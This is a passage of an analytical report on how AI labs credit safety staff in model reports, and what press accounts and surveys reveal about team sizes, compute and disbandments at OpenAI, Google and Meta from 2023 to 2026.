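The credits contain 92 core contributor entries, 81 of which have "lead", "co-lead" or "vice lead" in the title. Those 81 entries belong to 76 people. If all 76 had managed a team, OpenAI would have had one manager for every 2.7 other people on the list.

That would be a strange way to run a company, and it conflicts with reporting on OpenAI at around this stage. In The Information's undated article *The People Who Make OpenAI Run Fast*, current and former employees credited much of the company's success to a flat structure with relatively few managers over technical teams. The article's organisation chart shows 24 key decision-makers, fewer than a third of the number of leads.

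The credits distinguish leading work from managing people. Farhi is listed as "Manager of optimization team", but Jakub Pachocki is the optimization lead and Szymon Sidor the vice lead. Wojciech Zaremba managed the dataset team, while Qiming Yuan led the sourcing and processing of datasets. Only four of the 92 titles mention a team. Others describe a task one person could have done almost alone, such as "Initial prototype lead".

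In an even clearer case, the GPT-4V credits list Madeline Boyd as the lead for trust and safety engineering and name no one else under that subheading. Boyd may have managed other engineers who worked on something else, but was the only member of the group on this project. The page spells Boyd's first name three different ways, so a program that matches exact spellings would count three people.

A lead title is good evidence that someone was responsible for a piece of work, but poor evidence that they managed anyone, and it shows almost nothing about their authority over a release. Agarwal's title for GPT-4, "Launch safety lead", could describe someone with the power to stop the launch or someone who made sure the safety tasks were finished by the launch date, and the list doesn't show which. Altman, who according to The Information delegated broad authority to a handful of lieutenants, has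 a single entry in the list and no title.

### People the list leaves out

OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. It used their work to change the model, for example by collecting extra training data to make it better at refusing requests for dangerous chemical recipes. The report names only 41 of these experts, all in the acknowledgements. Only one of them, Sam Manning, is also in the credits. Adding the other 40 to the broad count would raise the share of people with a safety role from 36% to 44%.

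That figure would be a misleading measure of OpenAI's staff, but leaving the experts out makes the testing look smaller than it was. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also states that taking part in the red teaming didn't mean endorsing OpenAI's deployment plans. The experts could report what they found, but nothing in the credits suggests that they had a vote on deployment.

The list of 279 people also omits many OpenAI employees, so a percentage of the list can't be read as a percentage of the company. The report thanks every OpenAI team member it doesn't mention, including those in recruiting, finance and human resources. It also thanks Microsoft's safety teams without naming anyone in them, so the list doesn't include everyone who helped make GPT-4 safe.

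For anyone interested in alignment, the most important gap in the GPT-4 credits is research that had nothing to do with GPT-4. The GPT-4V credits show how large such a gap can be. Of the 27 people listed under model safety or refusals for GPT-4, 19 don't appear in the GPT-4V credits, including Leike. Most of them were probably still at OpenAI, working on something else.

The list may also credit people who did no work on GPT-4 itself. Katarina Slama, for example, appears only under the subheading for foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work, which covers an earlier project. Yet that subheading leaves out Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell, the two InstructGPT authors who had already left OpenAI.

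## December 2023 onward: Gemini, Llama 3 and system cards credit people differently

The GPT-4 credits grouped people by the kind of work they did. Other labs didn't copy this layout, and OpenAI soon changed it. Google first sorted people by their role on the project and later stopped sorting them at all. Meta sorted them by how long they had worked on the model. Anyone tracking safety staff from one model to the next therefore has to work out how people got onto each list and what their position in it means.

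### Google: titles in 2023, none in 2025

*Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, credited more than a thousand people and defined their roles, which OpenAI hadn't done for GPT-4. Leads were responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, core contributors had a significant impact throughout, and contributors were partly involved. A handful of people had broader titles, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

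Each of the 34 "Gemini leads" has an area, and only Jilin Chen's is safety. Three leads in a separate group for the Gemini app also have safety in their titles: Andras Orban, Aurelien Boffy and Harish Ganapathy. Given Google's definition of a lead, these titles are fairly good evidence, and better evidence than GPT-4's lead titles, that safety had its own sub-team with someone in charge. But Gemini's staff came from Google DeepMind, Google Research, Cloud and other parts of the company, so members of a safety sub-team may have had regular managers outside it.

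The credits don't show how large Chen's sub-team was, because they list no area for anyone below the leads. Readers who know the field can recognise a few names. The report cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Five of the paper's 21 authors are core contributors to Gemini: Toby Shevlane, Mary Phuong, Will Hawkins, Vijay Bolina and Allan Dafoe. They probably did similar work on Gemini, but this is a guess from their publications.

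According to the report, the order within each role is random. That can't be true of the 34 leads, because the co-leads of each area are always next to each other, in alphabetical order by first name. Safety's position between human data and tool use is weak evidence that it belonged to post-training, since Google may have listed the areas in whatever order was convenient.

The report's text describes many more people doing safety work than its credits identify. In 24 countries, 164 employees tested Gemini Advanced, a version of the app that used the largest model, with more than 1,400 queries, or about nine each. For tests involving video, staff worked with the Google Principles Pioneers, a group of more than 1,000 employees who look for problems with fairness and human rights. Child safety experts from Google's Trust and Safety organisation helped write prompts that might provoke harmful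 answers. If Google had credited every Pioneer under a safety heading, safety would have looked like one of the largest parts of the project, even if most of them had spent only a few hours on it.

Google has revised the Gemini report since December 2023, and the current version credits leads for the "Gemini App", which was still called Bard that December. The contributor list is therefore not a reliable record of who worked on Gemini at its launch.

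Reports on two smaller models from 2024 show how much identifying safety contributors depends on the headings. *CodeGemma* (Zhao, Hui and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model for writing computer code, thanks six people for help with "Ethics and Safety", including Jenny Brennan and Antonia Paterson. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) lists both women as ordinary contributors, and the Gemini 1.0 list includes Brennan as a core contributor without a title. A search for the word "safety" would find Brennan in only the first of these three lists.

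In July 2025 Google stopped listing contributors' roles. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) credits researchers, engineers and operations staff in a single list without titles or areas. The list has 3,295 names, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*.

This list is supposedly in random order too, but the researcher David Ha noticed that the first initials of the first 43 people spell "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH". Gheorghe Comanici is listed first, and so appears first in citations of the report, because the joke starts with a G. The order doesn't indicate seniority.

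A search for "safety" in the credits finds four leads for Gemini 1.0 and none for Gemini 2.5, because Google changed how it credited people. Jilin Chen is still on the list, between Zack Nado and Maxwell Chen, but without a title. Hassabis also appears without his title, between Karina Zainullina and Danny Vainstein, although he was still running Google DeepMind. The missing titles are therefore not evidence that Google had abolished its safety team. Nor can we tell from the list whether Jilin Chen had the same job in 2025 as in 2023.

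### Meta: time instead of rank

Meta changed how it credited contributors between two versions of Llama, its family of open models. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 of the 68 people it credits in two leadership groups and the rest as core contributors or contributors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines core contributors as people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and contributors as people who worked on it for at least one fifth. It lists about 240 core contributors and 320 contributors alphabetically by first name, without teams or titles.

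The Llama 3 paper drops the leadership groups and lists all 13 leaders as core contributors. Four others, Diana Liskovich, Igor Molybog, Andrew Poulton and Jeremy Reizenstein, went from core contributors to contributors. Under the new rule, this means only that they worked on Llama 3 for less than two thirds of the project, so it isn't evidence of a demotion. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, two executives whom the Llama 2 paper only thanked for their support, became core contributors.

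Llama 3's rule comes closer to measuring how much work people did than anything in the other lists, but it doesn't show what the work was for. As with Gemini, the only way to find safety staff is to match names with those on other papers.

The Llama 3 paper cites work on two of Meta's safety projects. Llama Guard is a model that checks prompts and answers for unsafe content, and CyberSecEval is a set of tests for cybersecurity risks. The citations name 24 people, though those for CyberSecEval leave out some authors. Fourteen of the 24 are in the Llama 3 credits, ten as core contributors and four as contributors. If all 14 worked full time while they were on the project and did only safety work, the time rule gives a range for their labour, measured in people working for the whole project:

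- At least 10 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/5 = 7.5 people.
- At most 10 × 1 + 4 × 2/3 = 12.7 people.

Both assumptions are doubtful. A person who worked on Llama 3 one day a week from start to finish would probably qualify as a core contributor. Some of the 14 may also have done other work, since Yuning Mao, who worked on Llama Guard, had already been a core contributor to Llama 2. The method also misses anyone whose safety work didn't lead to one of these papers. If the assumptions hold, the range is a reasonable estimate for these 14 people, but not for Meta's safety staff as a whole.

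*The Llama 4 Herd* (Adcock, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors in order of first name. Alexandre Rezende appears twice in a row, so the list needs cleaning before even a simple count.

### OpenAI: a separate part for safety

OpenAI split the information about GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, between several documents. The launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (13 May 2024), links to a separate contributions page. The system card is dated 8 August.

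OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a rule that is more useful for judging authority than a contributor's name. The company can deploy a model only if its risk score is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place, and can develop it further only if the score is "high" or lower. The scores come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework for severe risks. The rule could stop a release, so whoever sets the scores has real power. A contributor list would help only if it identified those people and showed that managers couldn't overrule them.

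OpenAI's undated credits for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, have two main parts, "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety". The second has seven headings.

| Safety heading | People | Of whom also listed under research |
|---|---|---|
| o1 safety leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety research | 14 | 4 |
| Safety infrastructure | 17 | 0 |
| Preparedness evaluations | 17 | 3 |
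| External red teaming | 3 | 0 |
| Internal red teaming | 4 | 3 |
| Safety leadership | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 17 |

The whole list has 256 role entries for 236 people. Safety accounts for 27% of the entries, 30% of the people and 26% by fractional counting. These three methods gave very different results for GPT-4. They give similar results here because people have only about 1.1 entries each, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4, so there is little double counting.

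Safety also looks much more specialised on the o1 list, where 53 of the 70 safety contributors have no other entries. Under the narrow definition, only two of GPT-4's 50 safety contributors had no other entries. OpenAI may have hired more specialists, but it also seems to have stopped crediting people for minor jobs, and that alone could have produced the change.

The red-teaming credits suggest that the crediting rule did change. The GPT-4 credits have 62 entries for internal adversarial testers, while the o1 credits have four for internal red teaming. OpenAI probably went from crediting everyone who tried to break the model to crediting only the people most responsible for the testing, since it is unlikely to have lost more than nine tenths of its testers. OpenAI also thanked outside testers on the o1 page without naming them, whereas it had named 41 in the GPT-4 report.

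Other parts of the o1 list are better evidence about organisation. Safety leads and safety leadership are separate groups, with no one in both. Perhaps the leads ran the safety work on o1 while the leadership managed safety staff more generally. Three of the seven people in the safety leadership, Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng and Mia Glaese, are also listed under "Supporting Leadership" in the research part, so they had some standing outside safety.

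None of the 15 people in these two groups is among the eight listed under "Executive Leadership", who include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. If the headings match the company's real hierarchy, the final decision about o1 may have belonged to executives who had no safety role on the project. That is plausible, but the layout of a credits page is weak evidence for it, since the safety leadership could have had a veto without any of its members being executives.

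### Comparing the lists

| Model | Date of the list | Names | How the list groups people | Can readers identify safety staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 279 | By area and task | Yes, from the subheadings |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 68 | By leadership and level of contribution | No |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023, later revised | More than 1,000 | By role, with areas for leads | Only four leads |
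| Llama 3 | July 2024 | About 560 | By share of the project's duration | Only by matching names with other papers |
| o1 | Undated | 236 | By research or safety, then by role or task | Yes, 70 people |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 3,295 | No groups | Only by matching names with other documents |

Even two lists from the same company can be hard to compare. Of the people credited for GPT-4, 18% had a safety entry under the narrow definition and 36% under the broad one. The figure for o1 is 30%, so safety seems to have become either a much larger part of OpenAI's work or a smaller one, depending on the definition used for GPT-4. The safety part of the o1 list falls somewhere between the two definitions. It includes red teaming and infrastructure, but has no headings for privacy or economic impact.

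The credits for people outside safety changed as well. The o1 credits have no headings for pretraining, deployment, legal work or communications, all of which had many names in the GPT-4 credits. If OpenAI had added 100 such people to the o1 list, the safety share would have fallen from 30% to 21% with the same people credited for safety, so these two lists can't settle the question.

Specific people are easier to follow than percentages. Johannes Heidecke was a co-lead for refusals and model safety on GPT-4 and is listed in the safety leadership for o1. Chong Zhang, the other co-lead, is listed under safety research for o1. Sandhini Agarwal and Kai Xiao had safety titles for GPT-4 and are safety leads for o1. This suggests that OpenAI kept a core of experienced safety staff through at least these two projects, regardless of how many other people it chose to credit. The comparison only covers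 people who are on both lists, so it can't be used to study those who left or moved to other research.

Combining lists from different labs creates another problem, because people change employers. The names Keren Gu-Lemberg, Maja Trebacz and Jonathan Uesato are in the credits for both Gemini 1.0 and o1. Adding the two lists together to estimate the size of the industry would count them twice. A program that looks for matching names might also miss someone who is listed under different first names. Amelia Glaese, the human data lead for Gemini 1.0, is presumably the Mia Glaese in o1's safety leadership.

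If so, Glaese's move also shows that the categories are unreliable. Human data, the answers and ratings that people provide for training, counts as ordinary post-training in most classifications. A researcher counting safety staff by title would have included Glaese at OpenAI but not at Google. The work may have changed with the job, or the two companies may have had different names for similar skills.

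The staff who write these lists know that the categories are rough. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives each author's main role or roles but adds that the project relied on "fluid contributions across formal team boundaries". It lists Tyler Romero both for the design and training of the base model and for post-training. Frontier labs are larger and may have firmer boundaries between teams, but the Gemini and o1 credits also include people who worked across teams.

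### Companies and models as authors

A lab can also sign a document as a company without naming any individuals. OpenAI did this with its 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry. According to the blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck defended this by saying that the whole company had achieved the result. He objected to singling out the people who worked on the final stage, prompting the model and checking its proof.

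Bubeck's argument also applies to contributor lists, which can leave out an alignment researcher whose method the company adopted two years earlier. Listing the company as the author avoids that unfairness, but outsiders then learn nothing about who did the work.

Anthropic, by contrast, credited its model Claude as an author when it announced its own result on the Erdős problem. Many academics reject this practice. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock says the people who use them should supervise the work, disclose what the AI did and answer questions about it.

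The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, asks mathematicians not to grant authorship to AI systems, according to The Next Web. The newsletter post *Quick clarification on authorship* calls this a political position, not a logical consequence of what an author is. It also says several mathematicians didn't sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship.

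If labs began listing models in their safety testing credits, counting names would become even less informative. One entry for Claude could represent an hour of automated tests or work that would have taken a hundred people a year. Leaving the model out would hide that work, so a small safety team with a large computing budget would look weaker than it was.

The way mathematics papers credit people doesn't establish how labs do so in documents for models such as GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude 5.2. A document can name a company as its author and still credit individuals, as the GPT-4 report does, including for the system card.

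The o1 credits have no heading for the system card. Readers can see who worked on preparedness evaluations and red teaming, but not who wrote up the results or decided which ones to publish. Those choices matter when a test has an awkward result, because a writer might put it in the summary, mention it only late in the card or leave it out. The credits don't identify anyone an outsider could ask about it.

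## May 2024 to February 2026: press reports and departures test what team names suggest

Contributor lists show who worked on a model, but not whether the people credited for safety had the time, computing power or support they needed. Outsiders learned more about this in May 2024, when both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in the same week and people who knew the team began talking to reporters. These accounts are much harder to check than contributor lists.

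### A promise of 20%

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A researcher who found an alignment team in the InstructGPT paper of 2022 and a Superalignment team in 2023 could easily think OpenAI had two teams, and count the same people twice.

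The promise was also less definite than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold by the fourth year, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not for the team alone. It expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the computing power they used towards the 20%.

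The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the commitment in the fourth year. The team's first-year share could therefore have been as low as 1% or as high as 20%.

### Refused requests

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew how the team worked, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. Its regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was far smaller. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

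This is evidence about authority as well as resources. A company co-founder helped lead Superalignment, and the company had publicly promised the team computing power, but the team couldn't use it without approval from outside executives.

Two years later, in April 2026, Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article gave a more precise figure for the team's share of compute, about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That would fit the slowest of the three schedules, under which OpenAI had to provide very little until the fourth year, but the company disbanded the team after ten months.

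The refusals are better evidence than the percentage because they don't depend on how anyone defines the 20%. They would be stronger evidence if Kahn had also reported how often OpenAI refused other teams, since most research teams want more chips than they get.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Readers can't tell how many of them had been on the team, or whether they had discussed their accounts beforehand. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon rehired him. One said the shortages had been there from the start. That disagreement is reassuring, because people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same timing.

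The likely explanation for the shortage also depends on when it began. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its computing power. If the shortage began after the vote, the team may have gone short because Sutskever had lost his influence. If it began on the first day, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the computing power it had promised.

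### What the leaders said when they left

Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities before reaching a "breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Sutskever, by contrast, said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI uses that term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

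A polite farewell from this period is weak evidence that the employee left content. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork. But as long as employees believed the threat, they had a strong financial reason not to criticise OpenAI. This pressure partly offsets the bias of press interviews towards unhappy leavers.

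OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in public. They thanked him, said OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work, and emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. That is a real disagreement about what safety research should be. But Kahn's account of their reply gives no figure for the team's computing power, although OpenAI must have known the approximate amount, and publishing it might have ended the argument. Anthropic later published a similar figure, an estimate of about 6% for safety work in general.

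Someone with only public lists and papers would have missed all of this, because Superalignment looked like a healthy team from outside. It had famous leaders, and in December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

### From about 30 people to about 16

In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is a loss of about 47%. The count covers people concerned with the long-term risks of extremely capable systems. It excludes other staff who, Goldman notes, were working on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

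As Goldman words it, the figure is the number of people left from an original group, not the size of a department. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers that summer, it would have had 26, and Kokotajlo could still have said that only 16 of the original 30 were left.

Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, so he was well placed to know who belonged to such a small group. But he quit in April, before Leike and Sutskever resigned, and didn't see the later departures from inside. His friends still doing AGI safety work at the company may have kept him informed, though Goldman doesn't explain how Kokotajlo arrived at the number.

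The article names ten people who had left, which makes a total of about 14 quite plausible, especially if Kokotajlo counted himself.

Contributor lists could mislead readers about two of the ten. John Schulman led the reinforcement learning and alignment area for GPT-4, so a count by main job might have put him under post-training. Jonathan Uesato is in the credits for o1, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Goldman's article, so anyone using those credits as a staff list would have thought he still worked there.

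The reasons for the departures are less certain than the number. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up". He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

OpenAI did not comment at first. A day later, Fortune added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The statement neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's count. This supports his count only slightly, because a company has good reason to correct a damaging number that is badly wrong, but many companies won't discuss staffing at all.

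In October, Fortune (2024) repeated the count without its definition, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That phrase seems to include everyone working on refusals and misuse. The o1 credits list 70 people under safety, and fourteen departures would be only a fifth of a group that size.

The October article is more useful for understanding who had authority. Its sources said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. That left OpenAI with little evidence for applying its rule about risk scores. Fortune also reported that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. If so, an executive made the final decision in at least some of these disputes.

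### Two smaller teams

OpenAI ended two more teams with safety-related names over the next year and a half.

| Team | Dates | Reported size | Remit | Where people or projects went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Not reported | Policy research, and advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | The chief economist's team, Mission Alignment and other teams |
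| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Seven | Explaining OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI | Other teams |

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness and announced its end along with his own departure. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the policy teams he had led started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and drove its first several system cards. Neither job is obvious from the name "AGI Readiness", so a researcher sorting teams by name would probably have filed the team under policy and missed its part in deployment safety.

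Fortune treated the end of the team as a further sign that OpenAI's focus was shifting. Brundage's own account is milder. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and he still thought most people with the chance to work at OpenAI should take it. He also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. His favourable comments about OpenAI deserve caution, because he was still an employee when he published them and he warned that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from the inside.

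Rosie Campbell, who was less senior, described the same reorganisation in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that team members had the chance to find other jobs at the company, but that she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. In the GPT-4 credits, Campbell was one of only two people with a narrow safety entry and no other role. A company can truthfully say that everyone on a team could stay, even if closing the team ends a specialist's work there.

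Campbell gave this account under oath, which is a reason to trust it more than an anonymous remark, but the newspaper's version gets a date wrong. It says Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would also be disbanded, when that had already happened in May. Either Campbell or the reporter could have made the mistake. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but we can't infer from a verdict on Musk's claims what jobs were open to Campbell.

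The third team, Mission Alignment, is the easiest to misread because it existed to promote the company's mission, not to align models. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called it "a support function" to help employees and the public understand that mission. A count of alignment researchers for 2025 should exclude its seven members, and we can infer very little about alignment research from its end.

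Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news in February 2026 and reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". The writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. That is a reason to want confirmation, which both Achiam and OpenAI provided.

Achiam's and OpenAI's explanations don't fit together very well. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, while OpenAI said the team's members would do similar work elsewhere. Perhaps one project had finished and the rest of the work was continuing, but neither statement makes this clear.

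### When the work continues without the team

When a company dissolves a team, it no longer wants a separate group with that name and manager, but the staff may still work there and their research may continue.

A lab can have good reasons to integrate a safety team into its research teams. After Leike's resignation, OpenAI said it would integrate Superalignment's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the possible benefits seriously but agreed that critics had reason to be sceptical. A separate safety team can write excellent papers that go unread by the people training the next model. If the team's members sit with those people, their ideas may get used sooner.

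The best evidence that some of the work survived is Kokotajlo's statement to Goldman that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Unlike a spokesperson, Kokotajlo had no reason to say this, because he was a critic and it weakened his case.

Even so, without a shared leader, 25 researchers scattered across a company must each persuade a manager with other priorities, and nobody has the job of asking for a fifth of the chips. Superalignment couldn't get the computing power even with a leader, so it's hard to see how its former members would do better separately, unless their new managers wanted the work for their own models.

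Each time a team is disbanded, its work also becomes harder to trace. Brundage arranged for some AGI Readiness projects to go to Mission Alignment. Sixteen months later OpenAI disbanded that team too and didn't disclose its members' new assignments, so an outsider who wanted to know whether a particular project from 2024 still existed no longer had a team to ask about.

The press and a lab sometimes disagree only about what to call a change. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. But nobody disputed that different senior staff were now responsible for different risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Recording the team only as "disbanded" or "not disbanded" would leave out that more useful information.

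### Insiders who saw more safety work

Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in mid-2025 after about a year and gave a more favourable account than most people who had left earlier. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), French-Owen wrote that safety was a larger part of the company than its online critics might lead people to think, and that many people were building safety systems.

This contradicts Kokotajlo much less than it seems to. French-Owen saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. Some people worked on the theoretical risks, but that work wasn't the company's focus. Kokotajlo had counted only people concerned with the long-term dangers. OpenAI could easily have lost half of that small group while the number of people working on practical risks grew.

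French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work. Kokotajlo had complained of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. Although French-Owen was defending the company's safety work and Kokotajlo was attacking its priorities, both accounts imply that counting the names on published papers would miss some of the people doing this work.

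French-Owen had no obvious grudge and said he didn't leave because of "personal drama". But he joined in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended, so he couldn't compare OpenAI before and after. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, as Willison (2025) noted, which put him in the top 30% by length of service after only a year. In a company that size, "many people" could mean 60 or 300.

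In August 2024, the same month as Kokotajlo's count, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team said it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). When a reader asked how large it was, a member answered that anything from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who counted as part of the team. Like Kokotajlo's 30, that range excludes people working on the safety of current models.

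Working backwards, Google DeepMind's team would have had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. At the lower end, it grew from about 16 to about 30, while Kokotajlo's group at OpenAI shrank from about 30 to about 16. The similarity of the numbers is mostly coincidence. Google DeepMind's figure includes new staff and Kokotajlo's apparently doesn't, and both are approximate, so the direction of change is more believable than the exact sizes. Fifty is 67% more than 30, so a different definition of the team could change the total by more than either year's growth did.

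Current staff have a reason to sound cheerful, since a growing team attracts applicants. But their colleagues would notice an invented growth rate, and this team was frank about how arbitrary its boundary was. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the team's head, Rohin Shah, argued that getting safety work implemented among a company's competing constraints was harder than knowing what work to do. More researchers would help with that only if other teams adopted what they produced.

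By 2026, counting only Shah's team would also have left out much of Google's safety work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that Shah's team had done much of the company's work on severe risks in 2024, but that this work was now spread across a huge number of teams. They described the change as an expansion, whereas OpenAI's critics had described a similar spreading of safety staff as a loss.

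Shah and Farquhar gave an example that outsiders could look into. They said their interpretability researchers had helped build probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, into Gemini's protections against misuse. OpenAI said the seven people from Mission Alignment were doing "similar work" but didn't name a project.

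## September 2025 to March 2026: estimates of how many people work on safety

Kokotajlo's "about 16" and French-Owen's "many people" could both be true of OpenAI, because the two men meant different groups. Three later figures for the company's safety staff (15, about 200 and 650) also cover different groups.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a survey of organisations that work on AI safety, put OpenAI at 15 full-time equivalents (FTE). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the March 2026 column in which Olson estimated safety's share of the staff at four labs, gives a figure of about 200. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives 650 in its entry *OpenAI — Safety Researchers* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in total in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT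 says* (Tetley, 2026).

| Figure for OpenAI | Source | Date | Share of 4,500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 FTE in technical research | McAleese | September 2025 | 0.3% |
| 25 FTE, including governance | McAleese | September 2025 | 0.6% |
| About 200 people | Mentat | March 2026 | 4.4% |
| 650 "safety researchers" | Longterm Wiki | December 2025 | 14.4% |

OpenAI was smaller in mid-2025, with about 3,000 employees. McAleese's figure of 15 would be 0.5% of that staff instead of 0.3%, so the date matters much less than the choice of figure.

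### McAleese's 15

McAleese's survey covers 70 organisations that do technical safety research, from university groups to frontier labs. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at how many people there work on safety. For the large labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and publications, and included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

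This is a sensible way to estimate the size of a nonprofit that publishes nearly all its work, but it works less well for OpenAI, which, according to French-Owen, doesn't publish most of its safety work.

The unit, "FTE", is also misleading, because McAleese's figure leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work unless they belong to a dedicated team. McAleese acknowledged this when a reader objected that the survey measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations. For a lab, his figure is closer to a headcount of specialist teams.

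Several readers thought McAleese's figures for labs were low. One was surprised by his estimates of 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and another believed Google DeepMind's team had passed 40. He had used the same method for OpenAI, though these objections weren't about it. Another reader noticed that he always revised past years' figures upward, and suggested that he was probably still undercounting the field by 50–100%. Raising his estimate of 15 for OpenAI by that much gives 23 to 30 people, far below 200.

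Fifteen could be a reasonable count of specialists in long-term risks. It is close to the 16 or so that Kokotajlo described to Goldman a year earlier, although McAleese may have known about that number when he made his guess. But the survey lists 31 FTE for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, including OpenAI's. It would be surprising if METR had twice as many technical safety staff as OpenAI.

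The survey can't show whether OpenAI's group was growing. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had the same number of staff as at the time of the survey, so he counted 15 people at OpenAI in every year from 2016 onwards. He found that the field had grown by 21% a year, but this reflects the founding of new organisations and shouldn't be applied to OpenAI.

### About 200

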